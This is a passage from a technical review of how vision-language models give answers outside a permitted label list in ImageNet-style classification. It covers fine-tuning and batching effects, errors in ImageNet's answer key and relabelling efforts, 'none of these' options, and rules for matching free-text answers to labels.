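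The features therefore contained enough information to separate most of the classes, but the model could not turn that information into the right words. Zhang and colleagues suggest this happened because training had not aligned the vocabulary of more than 10,000 words closely enough with the visual features, though they did not test this explanation separately.

The probe had two advantages, though, that complicate the comparison between 77.1 and 22.8 percent. It was trained on ImageNet's labelled images to match features to classes, while the untuned model had no such training. It also has exactly 1,000 outputs, so it can't give a synonym, a vaguer name or any other off-list answer. Synonyms account for little of the gap. When the team also accepted ImageNet's own alternative names, such as "crampfish" for "electric ray", LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose only from 22.8 to 24.6 percent. Vaguer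 names, such as "dog" for a particular breed, would still have counted as wrong, and the paper doesn't report how common they were.

Some of the difficulty may lie in the language model, since a model that can't match a label to a description of the object is unlikely to write that label when it sees the object. Liu and colleagues had one multimodal model describe each ImageNet picture without naming the object, then asked two text-only models to pick the class from 26 options. Qwen2 got 90.7 percent right, and Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5, got 70.7 percent. On "borzoi", a breed of dog, Qwen2 got 72 percent and Vicuna 14 percent. Multimodal models built on the two showed a similar gap when given the pictures themselves, scoring 92 and 20 percent on that breed.

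**From accuracy to off-list answers.** None of these results directly measures off-list answers. Zhang's frequency comparison and probe both used a prompt with no list, and Liu's team asked for answers as letters. The link to closed-list tasks is an inference, though a plausible one, and the invented bridge figures from the first section show how it would work. Without a list, "suspension bridge" had a probability of 0.26 and "Brooklyn bridge" had 0.30, so the odds of "suspension bridge" against "Brooklyn bridge" were about 0.9 to 1. Adding the list raised them to 14 to 1, a factor of about 16. Suppose training had rarely included the phrase "suspension bridge", so that its probability without the list was only 0.01. The odds would then start at 1 to 30, and the same factor would raise them only to about 1 to 2, so the off-list answer "Brooklyn bridge" would still be likelier.

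To test this explanation, someone would have to put the list in the prompt and check whether off-list answers are more common for classes with rare names. Kisel's results offer weaker evidence. The team's list uses revised ImageNet names. For example, it has "domestic ferret" where the original has "black-footed ferret", because nearly all the pictures in that class show domestic ferrets. If models were mostly repeating ImageNet's usual names from memory, many off-list answers would match the old names. Between 0 and 3.2 percent did, depending on the model. This rules out only the version of the explanation in which the familiar names come from ImageNet. Models could still be choosing names that are familiar from everyday language, such as "seagull" and "camera lens".

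The other clue comes from pictures in which the annotators found just one listed object. When that object matched the official label, GPT-4o answered outside the list on 3.4 percent of pictures, compared with 8.7 percent when it didn't match. Qwen3-VL's rate rose from 8.7 to 13.8 percent and LLaVA-OneVision's from 23.6 to 28.1 percent, while InternVL3.5's stayed at 0.8 percent. The rates were higher still when the picture showed nothing from the list. This fits the idea that a model is more likely to give an outside name when no permitted label is clearly the most probable. But pictures with disputed labels may be harder in other ways too, so the pattern doesn't show that familiar names are the cause.

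### Fine-tuning on another set of labels

Fine-tuning can make a model answer from the wrong list altogether. Zhai and colleagues showed this by training LLaVA on one dataset and then testing it on others with EMT, their closed-list test. They used the version of LLaVA from July 2023, whose projector is a single matrix $W$ applied to the image encoder's features $Z_v$:

$$H_v = W Z_v$$

The team compared two ways of training the model, keeping the image encoder fixed in both. In the linear set-up, they trained only $W$, which changes how visual information reaches the language model. In the LoRA set-up, they trained $W$ and also adjusted the language model. LoRA ("low-rank adaptation") does this efficiently by keeping each original weight matrix fixed and adding the product of two much smaller matrices. Within the language model, training changes only these smaller matrices.

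The training examples paired the question "What is the object in the image?" with an answer such as "The object is a(n) airplane." They contained no list of options, so the model had no practice in adapting its answer to one. Every answer came from a single set of labels.

The table below gives the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model on CIFAR-10, whose ten labels include "airplane", "cat" and "truck". The model scored 56.7 percent before the extra training. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

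| Trained on | Set-up | After 1 epoch (%) | After 2 epochs (%) | After 3 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | linear | 9.2 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | linear | 64.5 | 52.3 | 31.5 |
| *mini*Imagenet | linear | 49.5 | 45.0 | 39.0 |
| Handwritten digits | LoRA | 11.4 | 13.7 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | LoRA | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| *mini*Imagenet | LoRA | 8.0 | 5.8 | 4.4 |

One epoch of linear training on CIFAR-100 improved accuracy on CIFAR-10, but further epochs reversed the gain. Zhai and colleagues argue that a little training improves the match between visual features and words, while more training makes the model overfit to the new dataset. The models trained with LoRA got worse immediately. Training on digits hurt performance with both methods, and the team sees this as a reason to train on varied data.

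The answers themselves show what went wrong. The paper prints these replies to five CIFAR-10 pictures after one epoch of training on *mini*Imagenet:

| Picture | Linear version | LoRA version |
|---|---|---|
| airplane | airplane | aircraft carrier |
| cat | cat | black-footed ferret |
| deer | deer | white wolf |
| frog | frog | rhinoceros beetle |
| truck | automobile | garbage truck |

The linear version's answers are all on the list in the prompt, although "automobile" is wrong. The LoRA version's answers are all off the list and come from the labels of the dataset it had just trained on. Similarly, a version trained on CIFAR-100 called an airplane a "butterfly".

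The substituted labels tend to be close in meaning to the correct ones. Zhai and colleagues trained a LoRA version on CIFAR-10 and tested it on *mini*Imagenet, where it called 98 percent of Tibetan mastiffs "dog". It called Arctic foxes "dog" 74 percent of the time and "cat" 18 percent. It called aircraft carriers "ship" 75 percent of the time and "airplane" the other 25 percent. The researchers conclude that the visual information survived the training and that the model chose the closest name from the set it was trained on.

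The digit-trained LoRA version answered one image with "The airplane is 8." It names the correct object but ends with a digit, as if it had switched tasks midway. GPT-3.5, which judged the answers, marked this as wrong. A second scoring method replaces each answer with the permitted label that has the nearest text embedding, so "The airplane is 8." becomes "airplane". This raised the digit-trained LoRA version's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 7.0 to 62.0 percent, and the linear version's from 9.3 to 80.9 percent. The original model scored 68.1 percent by this method. Much of what the two versions had lost was therefore the ability to give a usable answer, rather than the ability to recognise the objects.

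This is the clearest causal evidence for any of the four explanations, because the model and the test stayed the same and only the training changed. However, the paper reports accuracy and selected examples, not the share of answers outside the list. The model is also from 2023, and training for three epochs on one narrow dataset is an extreme case.

Mixing the new examples with the original training data seems to avoid at least some of the damage. Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on ImageNet together with its original instruction data. The model reached 84.4 percent on ImageNet, and its score on TextVQA, a test of reading text in pictures, fell only from 58.2 to 58.0 percent. When they trained on ImageNet alone, the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about ImageNet objects fell from 38.0 to 30.6 percent.

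Liu and colleagues had less success with a similar mixture. Adding ImageNet to LLaVA-1.5's instruction data lowered its average accuracy on four general image datasets from 75.3 to 68.6 percent, a drop they attribute to overfitting. But their test asked for letters, so a model trained to write class names might have failed partly because it answered in the wrong format. They don't report how many answers weren't letters. When a model is fine-tuned for one list and then used with another, counting off-list answers before and after the training would help show whether it has this problem.

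### Several images in one request

Researchers often send several images in one request so that the model processes the long list only once. To test the effect of this, Kisel and colleagues sent 625 images one, five or ten at a time and asked for a numbered set of answers. They left out InternVL3.5 because it accepted only one image per request.

| Model | Off-list, 1 image | Off-list, 5 images | Off-list, 10 images | Accuracy, 1 image (%) | Accuracy, 10 images (%) |
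|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 168 | 233 | 258 | 42.6 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 28 | 44 | 61 | 65.0 | 64.2 |
| GPT-4o | 23 | 27 | 23 | 73.9 | 74.2 |

LLaVA-OneVision's off-list answers rose from 27 to 41 percent of images, and its accuracy fell sharply. GPT-4o showed no clear effect. Its answers vary a little between runs even with its randomness setting at zero, and 31 repeats with ten images per request averaged 30 off-list answers. A difference between 23 and 27 off-list answers is therefore well within the normal variation.

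Qwen3-VL is the clearest example of batching increasing off-list answers while accuracy hardly changed. On the 625 test images, its off-list rate was 4.5 percent with single images and 9.8 percent in batches of ten. Kisel's team chose batches of ten for Qwen3-VL and GPT-4o because accuracy was stable, and used single images for LLaVA-OneVision. Qwen3-VL's off-list rate of 10.5 percent in the main experiment therefore comes from batches of ten. InternVL3.5 received one image at a time, so the large gap between it and Qwen3-VL is partly a result of batch size.

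Sending pictures in a batch increases off-list answers most for those that come late in the request. LLaVA-OneVision gave 11 off-list answers for 63 photographs when it received each one alone, and 28 when each came last in a batch of five. For 63 photographs that came first, the count rose only from 18 to 20. These samples are small, but harder pictures can't explain the difference because each comparison used the same photographs.

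The reason results are worse for later pictures is less certain. The model might confuse one picture with another, but the other picture's label would usually be on the list too, so confusion alone would mostly produce on-list errors. A longer input may weaken the influence of the list or of the instruction to use it. That would also fit the idea that long lists cause off-list answers, but Kisel's team did not test this explanation. They found that the mix of classes in a batch affects the answers, so they shuffled the images. Sending one image per request is the safest way to measure off-list rates. If that is too expensive, a pilot test should compare both off-list counts and accuracy at different batch sizes.

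### Models released in late 2026

A search found no published off-list rate for any model released in late 2026. Kisel's study appeared in March 2026, but its newest models date from 2025. The team considered GPT-5 but used GPT-4o because of problems with GPT-5's API. *G2D*, from August 2026, also used Qwen3-VL.

The nearest evidence on a newer model comes from *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding* (2026), which gave Claude Opus 5.5 cropped pictures of single objects and ten class names to choose from. The model was right 80 to 100 percent of the time on four fine-grained datasets. Every off-list answer counts as an error, so at most 20 percent of its answers on each dataset were off-list, and possibly none.

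On a fifth dataset, of microscope images of cells, Opus 5.5 scored close to chance when it had only the names, without example pictures. Guessing from the list would produce that result, whereas a model that often answered outside the list when unsure would tend to score below chance, as BLIP2 did. This suggests that Opus 5.5 mostly stayed on a list of ten names even when it could not recognise the object. We can infer little from this about a list of 1,000 names, where the older models had most of their trouble.

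## Preparing the label list and the answer key

Faults in the label list and answer key produce some errors of both kinds, and these will be counted against the model unless the faults are repaired before scoring. ImageNet's class "black-footed ferret" is misnamed, so a model that correctly answers "domestic ferret" for one of its photographs has gone off the original list. Another photograph has the official label "pier" but shows a suspension bridge and a cliff, so a model that correctly answers "suspension bridge" is marked as making an on-list error. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), who give the pier example in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and found that about 12 percent of the official labels were wrong.

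### Names that overlap or mislead

ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. ImageNet's photographs came from image searches and often don't match the WordNet definitions. WordNet defines a "sunglass" as a convex lens for starting fires with sunlight, but the photographs in that class look just like those in the class "sunglasses". The class "tiger cat" mixes striped tabby cats, tigers and a small wild cat called the oncilla.

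Kisel and colleagues handle overlapping classes with an equivalence set, which is a list of pairs of names that the scorer treats as interchangeable. They have twelve pairs, and their reasons differ:

| Reason for accepting either name | Pairs |
|---|---|
| People use the names for the same thing | notebook computer / laptop; cassette player / tape player |
| The two classes contain mostly the same kind of photograph | sunglass / sunglasses; tights or leotard / bathing suit; projectile / missile; bathtub / tub; Eskimo dog / Siberian husky |
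| A photograph seldom shows the difference | bookstore / library; lakeshore / seashore; breastplate / cuirass; printer / photocopier; water jug / drink pitcher |

The pairs in the last row are a compromise. A visible cash register can show that a room full of books is a bookstore, but the scorer will still accept "library" because the rule covers every photograph in both classes. An evaluator who cares about that difference could leave the pair out of the set and record both labels only for photographs that could show either place.

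Equivalent labels are also interchangeable, so equivalence doesn't suit a broad class and a narrow one, such as "mushroom" and "agaric". Volkov and colleagues told their annotators to pick the most specific class that applied, and their software added the broader one. "Mushroom" is then correct for an agaric, but "agaric" is wrong for other mushrooms. Some classes overlap only for certain objects, and annotators gave those objects both labels. A woollen cardigan, for example, counts as both "cardigan" and "wool", which are separate ImageNet classes.

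Someone preparing a new list can use the team's procedure. Before labelling anything, each annotator looked through the photographs in a class, wrote a definition that fitted them, and proposed a new name if the old one was misleading. Annotators worked on groups of related classes, with a median of seven classes per group, so they saw easily confused classes together. The team still had to revise its definitions repeatedly as annotators found new borderline cases.

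### The weasel family

Four ImageNet classes from the weasel family have most of these faults. In American English, "weasel" can mean any member of the family, so the name also covers the other three classes, although most of the true weasels in the pictures are of one species, the least weasel. "Polecat" is also a name for skunks in some varieties of English. The European polecat is the ancestor of the domestic ferret and can interbreed with it, and people often tell the two apart by the surroundings rather than the animal. The "black-footed ferret" class is misnamed, and Kisel's team calls it "domestic ferret".

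Each class has 50 validation images. An expert relabelled them for an earlier study, and the percentages that Kisel and colleagues report imply these counts for the 159 images in their comparison:

| Class | Official label and expert agree | All images the expert put in the class |
|---|---|---|
| weasel | 22 | 26 |
| mink | 34 | 40 |
| polecat | 16 | 28 |
| domestic ferret | 40 | 65 |

The official label was right for only 112 of the 159, or 70 percent, even after the team had renamed the ferret class.

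These errors reversed the ranking of two models. With the full list in its prompt, GPT-4o scored 64 percent on the 159 images against the official labels, well below the 74 percent of EVA-02, a conventional classifier trained on ImageNet. Against the expert's labels, GPT-4o scored 84 percent and EVA-02 scored 81. GPT-4o recognised all 26 animals that the expert called weasels. It had seemed particularly bad at weasels under the official labels, because it gave that answer for only 23 of the 50 images with that label.

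The corrected key also revealed a real weakness in GPT-4o, which identified only 5 of the 28 polecats, though it identified all 65 ferrets. EVA-02 identified 23 of the polecats but only 39 of the ferrets. The official labels are correct for 40 of the ferrets, nearly the same number. The most likely explanation is that EVA-02 learned to mislabel ferrets from the errors in ImageNet's labels.

### Relabelling 31,250 photographs

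For their main test, Kisel and colleagues relabelled every validation image in 625 of the 1,000 classes. They left out most wild animals because people without expert knowledge can't label them reliably. Annotators had to record every ImageNet class that they could see in a photograph, or state that there was none. This sorted the images into five categories:

| Valid labels in the photograph | Images | Share (%) |
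|---|---|---|
| One, the same as the official label | 16,177 | 51.8 |
| One, different from the official label | 1,894 | 6.1 |
| Several, including the official label | 10,756 | 34.4 |
| Several, without the official label | 1,078 | 3.4 |
| None | 1,345 | 4.3 |

57.8 percent of the images had one valid label and 37.9 percent had several. The official label was missing from the new set for 2,972 of the 29,905 images with any valid label, or about one in ten.

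The share of images with several labels depends partly on how hard annotators look. Volkov and colleagues first asked for every visible object, and annotators began finding things a few dozen pixels wide that they could recognise only from context. The team then asked only for objects that stand out on first viewing. It reports several labels for 33.3 percent of all validation images, while four earlier projects, some covering only part of the set, reported between 11 and 22 percent. People who publish an answer key should therefore include the instructions given to annotators.

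### Scoring against several labels

Kisel and colleagues count an answer as correct if it matches any valid label or its equivalent. Let $L_i$ be the set of valid labels for image $i$ and $E$ the set of equivalent pairs. The labels that the scorer accepts are

$$L_i^* = L_i \cup \{\, b \mid \text{there is an } a \in L_i \text{ with } \{a, b\} \in E \,\}$$

If the annotators found a laptop and a desk, $L_i^*$ contains "laptop", "desk" and "notebook computer". Accuracy over a set of images $I$ is the average of the individual marks $\alpha_i$, where $p_i$ is the model's answer:

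$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p_i \in L_i^* \text{ or } L_i \text{ is empty} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The prompt asks for the main object, but this formula gives full marks for any labelled object, however small. On photographs that Volkov's team gave several labels, GPT-5.4 named a valid object 77 percent of the time but the largest one only 51 percent. The largest object isn't always the main one, so 51 percent is too harsh a figure, but the gap shows how much the score depends on the rule. The team also offers a stricter test, which crops photographs so that each crop contains exactly one labelled object. Google's Gemma 4 scored 65.8 percent on those crops and 75.4 percent on the full photographs.

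The other lenient part is the clause for images with no valid label, which marks every model correct on 1,345 images. This helps weak models most. If the scorer left those images out, PaliGemma 2, an open model from Google, would fall from 47.9 to 45.6 percent, and EVA-02 only from 90.0 to 89.6. Volkov and colleagues exclude such images from scoring, which seems the better choice.

### Who gains from a better key

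The new labels raised the scores of multimodal models much more than those of conventional classifiers. The table shows some results from Kisel's study, using whichever format, with or without a list, suited each multimodal model better. When an answer matched no class name, the scorer replaced it with the nearest one.

| Model | Type | Official labels (%) | New labels (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
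| PaliGemma 2 | multimodal | 37.1 | 47.9 | +10.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | multimodal | 62.0 | 70.6 | +8.6 |
| GPT-4o | multimodal | 76.4 | 82.4 | +6.0 |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | CLIP-style | 84.1 | 87.1 | +3.0 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | conventional | 88.2 | 88.9 | +0.7 |
| EVA-02 | conventional | 90.1 | 90.0 | −0.1 |

Conventional classifiers gain least from the corrected labels because they learned from ImageNet's labels. Their training rewards them for predicting ImageNet's label even when another would be better. A classifier that reproduced every official label would score 100 percent on the old key but only about 90.5 percent on the new one, including free marks. EVA-02 is already close to that classifier, so it loses about as many marks as it gains when the labels are corrected. On the photographs whose only valid label differs from the official one, EVA-02 scored 27 percent, while GPT-4o,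 though weaker overall, scored 38 percent.

A simpler explanation, that models with more errors have more to gain, accounts for only part of the pattern. PaliGemma 2 gained the most points, but it started with errors on 63 percent of images, and the new key removed only about a sixth of those errors, compared with about a quarter of GPT-4o's. The number of errors doesn't explain why the new key failed to reduce EVA-02's error rate, which started at about 10 percent.

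Free marks don't explain the gains either. Volkov and colleagues gave no free marks, used all 1,000 classes, and still found gains of 5.1 points for GPT-5.4, 6.1 for Qwen3-VL and 5.4 for Gemma 4, but only 0.05 for EVA-02. Those models answered without a list, so the size of the gain may differ in a closed-list task.

### Checking the new key

Kisel and colleagues also tested their own corrections. They gave annotators the 2,972 images that had lost their official label a second time. Each annotator saw four proposals in random order, without being told their sources: the first-pass labels, the official label, GPT-4o's answer and SigLIP 2's answer. On about half of these images, GPT-4o had given a valid answer that disagreed with the first-pass labels.

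In those disputed cases, annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to the existing labels for 52.6 percent of images with one first-pass label and 49.5 percent of images with several. The first-pass labels were completely wrong in 50.6 percent of the single-label disputes and 8.7 percent of the multi-label ones. These are poor results for trained annotators, but they come from about 1,500 of the hardest images, and the rest of the key is probably much better.

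They may also make GPT-4o look more reliable than it is. Hiding a proposal's source stops annotators from deferring to a famous model, but accepting a label on the screen is still easier than thinking of one. The first pass had a similar problem, because the software displayed a model's 20 most likely labels beside each photograph. Kisel's team accepted the risk of bias because the suggestions kept annotators from overlooking objects, which was reasonable given that nobody can remember 1,000 classes. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that suggestions may influence their annotators too. In their second check, which was still under way when they published, the suggestions came from multimodal models. A key made this way can become biased towards the answers of the models it is supposed to test.

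Neither study measured the effect by having other annotators label the same images without suggestions. An evaluator could do so on a few hundred images at modest cost and take the suggestions from models not being tested.

### Images that no label fits

One ImageNet photograph officially labelled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish that has no ImageNet class. A model forced to choose from the list can't answer correctly, so its choice reflects how it balances accuracy against following instructions. That choice shouldn't count towards the misclassification or hallucination rate without a separate label.

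Annotators find it hard to establish that no label fits an image. For *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) started with 2,597 images that Volkov's annotators had not assigned to any class, most of them marked "uncertain". Two annotators examined each image independently, using a description by GPT-5.4, reverse image search results, the original label, and two sets of ImageNet classes that might be confused with the object. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and the image counted as ambiguous unless all three agreed.

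Only 655 images were judged to show an identifiable object from outside the list. Another 962 contained a listed class, and 980 remained ambiguous. Even among the 474 images that the earlier annotators had confidently marked as containing no ImageNet class, 197 did contain one. Kisel's 1,345 images had no comparable check, so some probably have a valid label too, and some of the on-list answers that models gave for them may be right.

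The 655 images cover 522 kinds of object and test whether a classifier can detect that an object is not on its list. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested conventional and CLIP-style classifiers, setting each one's threshold so that it accepted 95 percent of ordinary ImageNet images. The best conventional classifier still accepted 64 percent of the 655 images as members of some ImageNet class. More than half of the 655 show a close relative of their original class, such as a different breed or a similar instrument, which makes them unusually hard to reject.

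The CLIP-style models did much better when they were given names for objects outside the list. The team asked GPT-5.4 for 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class and added them as decoys. These decoys reduced the share of outside images that the largest SigLIP 2 model wrongly accepted from 72 percent to 51 percent. With the correct names of the 522 outside objects, the share was only 6 percent. The model could evidently distinguish these objects from the listed classes when it had a suitable name to compare the image with.

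### Adding a "none of these" option

The label list can include a "none of these" option, and without one a multimodal model may not object at all when the correct label is missing. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) tested models on questions about videos, removing the right answer without hinting that it might be missing. Nearly all the models pointed out its absence close to zero percent of the time. Even with an explicit option to reject the other answers, the models gave much more probability to the wrong answers than to that option.

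In *Reflexive Guidance*, Kim, Lee and Hwang (2024) tested a "none of these classes" option on image classification with a list of 200 ImageNet classes. They added it after noticing that models' answers for images from outside those classes often matched nothing on the list. In a second method, the model first looks at the image and suggests 20 similar and 20 dissimilar class names, which go into the list as decoys. The table shows how often models correctly placed an image outside the 200 classes.

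| Model | With "none of these classes" (%) | With the model's own decoys as well (%) |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-26B | 27 | 89 |
| InternVL2-76B | 56 | 91 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 96 |

The percentages leave out replies that broke the required format, so the two columns don't cover exactly the same images. Still, as with CLIP-style models, a specific alternative is easier to choose than a general refusal. The decoys didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary images either, and GPT-4o's rose slightly, from 90.6 to 91.6 percent. However, answers for some images with doubtful official labels became errors because the model had suggested a better name than the official one.

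Models can also overuse the option. In the same study, LLaVA-v1.6 rejected most images that showed a listed class, and its accuracy on such images was 2.45 percent. If the test had used only images outside the listed classes, the model would have looked excellent at rejecting them.

These models are from 2024, but later results are not clearly better. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas, 2026) removed the right answer from questions about fine-grained categories and added "None of the Above". Accuracy fell to between 3 and 33.5 percent. The shortness of "None of the Above" may be part of the reason, because the other options are descriptive phrases or sentences, and the same study found that models prefer longer options even when the image contradicts them. A list of bare class names would reduce that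 problem.

The wrong labels on the list also affect how often a model rejects it. *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on questions that offered up to four class names, plus "None of the above" and "I don't know". The true class was missing from 30 percent of the questions. When the wrong options were plausible, such as other diseases of the same crop, most models chose one of them more often than "None of the above". When the wrong options were implausible, such as diseases of a different crop, the models rejected the list more often whether or not it included the true class, so a higher rejection rate is not evidence that a model has detected a missing label.

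Their prompt rightly offered the two refusals separately. Unlike "I don't know", "None of the above" is a claim about the image and the list that can be true or false. Once it is on the list, choosing it wrongly is an on-list error. Volkov's annotators also had separate buttons in their software for "Not sure" and "None of ImageNet classes", and were told to use "Not sure" if they had any doubt.

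An evaluator who adds the option must also decide how many images should have it as the right answer. If $w$ is the share of such images, overall accuracy is a weighted average:

$$\text{Acc} = (1 - w)\,\text{Acc}_{\text{listed}} + w\,\text{Acc}_{\text{missing}}$$

Ranario and colleagues recalculated their results with $w$ at 10 and 50 percent instead of 30. One model's accuracy changed by 7.7 points and the order of the best models changed, even though the models' answers stayed the same. Because $w$ changed by 20 points, a 7.7-point shift means that the model's two accuracies were about 38 points apart. The overall accuracy doesn't show this gap, so a report should give both accuracies and the value of $w$. That value should match the share of unlisted objects that the model will encounter in use.

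## Sorting off-list answers and mapping them back

Once the label list and the answer key are sound, an evaluator can put every answer through the same four steps:

1. Normalise the text, so that capitals, punctuation and the like don't affect the result.
2. Check whether the answer exactly matches a permitted label.
3. Sort the answers that don't match by what is wrong with them.
4. Map those answers to permitted labels, if the test needs a label for every image.

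Sorting has to come before mapping because mapping discards the wording that sorting relies on. The usual method, nearest-label mapping, replaces an off-list answer with the permitted label whose text embedding is closest, so even "I don't know" becomes a label. Suppose three models see the photograph of the albatross on a breakwater and answer "albatros", "large white seabird" and "seagull". If "albatross" is the closest label to all three, all three are scored as correct. The mapped results no longer show that the first model misspelled the name, the second described the bird without naming it, and the third named the wrong bird. Evaluators should therefore keep the original answers and count off-list answers from those.

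### Normalising the text

Normalisation should remove only differences that no reader would care about. Kisel and colleagues only convert answers and labels to lowercase. *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues, 2025) also replaces dashes with spaces and strips other punctuation, which would have made Otter's "5." a permitted answer. Dropping "a" and "the" is also common. The same rules have to apply to the label list, and it is worth checking that they haven't made any two labels identical.

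Some answers surround the label with other text. Vajjala and Shimangaud (2025), in *Text Classification in the LLM Era*, used language models to sort short texts into categories. All the models added explanations to some of their labels, despite instructions not to and the use of software to control the format. For some open models this happened in as many as 10 percent of answers. The researchers counted these answers as classification errors, which is defensible if the question is whether a program can use the output, but their error rates then include correct labels in the wrong format. Stripping a fixed opening such as "The object is a" is safe enough, but extracting a label from a longer explanation is riskier because the explanation may also mention labels that the model rejected.

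Near-miss labels are harder to handle. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-MELO*, gave two commercial models short video clips of small gestures and a list of permitted labels, with an instruction to copy the labels exactly. They counted the clips for which at least one returned label failed to match:

| Dataset | Model | Clips | Clips with a mismatch | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iMiGUE | GPT-4o mini | 4,534 | 36 | 0.79 |
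| iMiGUE | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4,534 | 280 | 6.18 |
| MA-52 | GPT-4o mini | 5,586 | 441 | 7.89 |
| MA-52 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5,586 | 195 | 3.49 |

The models returned several ranked labels per clip, so the mismatch rate for the top label alone may be lower. GPT-4o mini did better than Gemini on one dataset and worse on the other, which suggests that the mismatch rate with one list does not reliably predict the rate with another.

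Many of the mismatches that Wang and colleagues print are trivial. "Touchng jaw" is a spelling mistake, and "Bowling head" is presumably meant to be "bowing head". "Adjusting tie" is the end of a permitted label, "Buckle button, pulling shirt collar, adjusting tie", and a program that split the reply at its commas could have produced the same fragment. Few people would call any of these hallucinations. A spelling rule can safely repair the first two if only one permitted label is within a letter or two of the answer. With "Touching or scratching jaw", someone has to decide whether the extra action changes the meaning, so answers like it should go on to the sorting step unrepaired.

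### Choosing a matching rule

Exact matching after normalisation accepts only permitted labels, so it is the right rule for counting off-list answers, but it is a poor way to decide whether a model recognised the object. *A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models* (2025) notes that exact matching often rejects answers that people would accept, and that many benchmarks use containment instead. Under containment, an answer is correct if the right label appears anywhere in it, so "The object in the image is a couch" counts as "couch".

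Containment's serious flaw is that it rewards a model for listing labels. On a test with equal numbers of pictures from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, a model that always answered with LENS's string of eight labels would score 80 percent without using the pictures, and one that always listed all ten labels would score 100 percent.

The containment rule can give the wrong result even for a short answer. *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* points out that the rule accepts "trash can" when the label is "can", and rejects "sofa" for "couch" and "labrador" for "labrador dog". An evaluator can remove the worst of these faults by matching only whole words and requiring the answer to contain exactly one permitted label, but this wouldn't help with synonyms. *oVQA* (2024), a benchmark of open-ended questions about images, gives the example of "a mountain lion" for a picture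 labelled "cougar", which fails both exact matching and containment.

A language model can judge such pairs because it can identify "mountain lion" and "cougar" as names for the same animal. *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* used Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, to give a yes-or-no verdict on answers to questions asked without a list. On pictures of particular car and aircraft models, the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision scored 0.0 percent by containment and 76.7 percent by the judge.

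Neither figure shows how often the model recognised the car or aircraft. The same answers had low embedding similarity to the labels, and the study interprets this combination as a sign of correct but generic answers, so the judge was probably accepting answers like "car". It also accepted "food" for a Caprese salad. A better prompt would ask whether the answer names the same thing as the label, a broader category or something else. A judge that sees only the two names still can't determine whether the picture supports the answer. It would be right that a camera lens is not a lens cap, but the picture may still show a camera lens.

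Snæbjarnarson and colleagues measured how often automatic rules match a model's answer to the same label a person would choose. They asked models to identify the species in wildlife photographs, without a list of options, and collected 416 different answers. They then matched each answer by hand to the best label in a taxonomy of 10,000 species and the groups they belong to. For instance, they matched "This is a bird" to birds rather than to any one species.

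| Rule | Same choice as the person (%) |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 17.5 |
| Label contained in the answer | 24.3 |
| Closest label, Sentence-BERT embeddings | 20.0 |
| Closest label, CLIP text embeddings | 30.3 |
| String matching in stages, with CLIP | 47.1 |

The staged method first looks for a label that appears word for word in the answer, starting with the ten labels that CLIP ranks closest. If it finds none, it looks for labels that share a run of four, three or two words with the answer. It relies on similarity alone only if that also fails. All the percentages are low because the choice was among thousands of names, and a closed-list test should be easier. But the gap between the last two rows is large, which is a good reason to try word matching before turning to embeddings.

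### How often models leave the list, and what they write instead

The most detailed figures on off-list answers come from Kisel and colleagues, who used exact matching with 1,000 labels. Their relabelled answer key separates photographs that show at least one listed object from the 1,345 that show none.

| Model | Off-list answers | All images (%) | Images with a valid label (%) | Images with none (%) |
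|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 271 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1,647 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 3,290 | 10.5 | 9.9 | 24.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 8,364 | 26.8 | 26.1 | 42.5 |

All four models gave off-list answers more often when the list had no valid label for the photograph. The difference was greatest for GPT-4o, which gave them more than three times as often. LLaVA-OneVision's rate was only about 1.6 times as high, because it gave off-list answers for a quarter of the photographs even when a valid label was available. Some of GPT-4o's off-list answers may therefore be sensible responses to a bad list, but this is less likely to explain most of LLaVA-OneVision's.

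Kisel's team also sorted the off-list answers into four types by comparing strings. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these approximate counts:

| Type of off-list answer | InternVL3.5 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-VL | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a permitted label | 59 | 582 | 882 | 3,035 |
| Another standard ImageNet name | 0 | 53 | 55 | 217 |
| Abstention | 3 | 105 | 0 | 3 |
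| Everything else | 209 | 907 | 2,353 | 5,109 |

An answer is part of a permitted label if the label contains all its words, in any order. For example, "bridge" is part of "suspension bridge". The label does not have to be the correct one for the image, so "bridge" would qualify even for a photograph of a teapot.

Some off-list answers are standard ImageNet names that the prompt's revised list had replaced, such as "black-footed ferret". A table of old and new names can convert these answers without guesswork.

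GPT-4o abstained 105 times, although it was instructed to return a label from the list and given no option to decline. The other three models almost never abstained. Counting abstentions as hallucinations adds 105 to GPT-4o's total and nothing to Qwen3-VL's, which penalises GPT-4o for expressing uncertainty.

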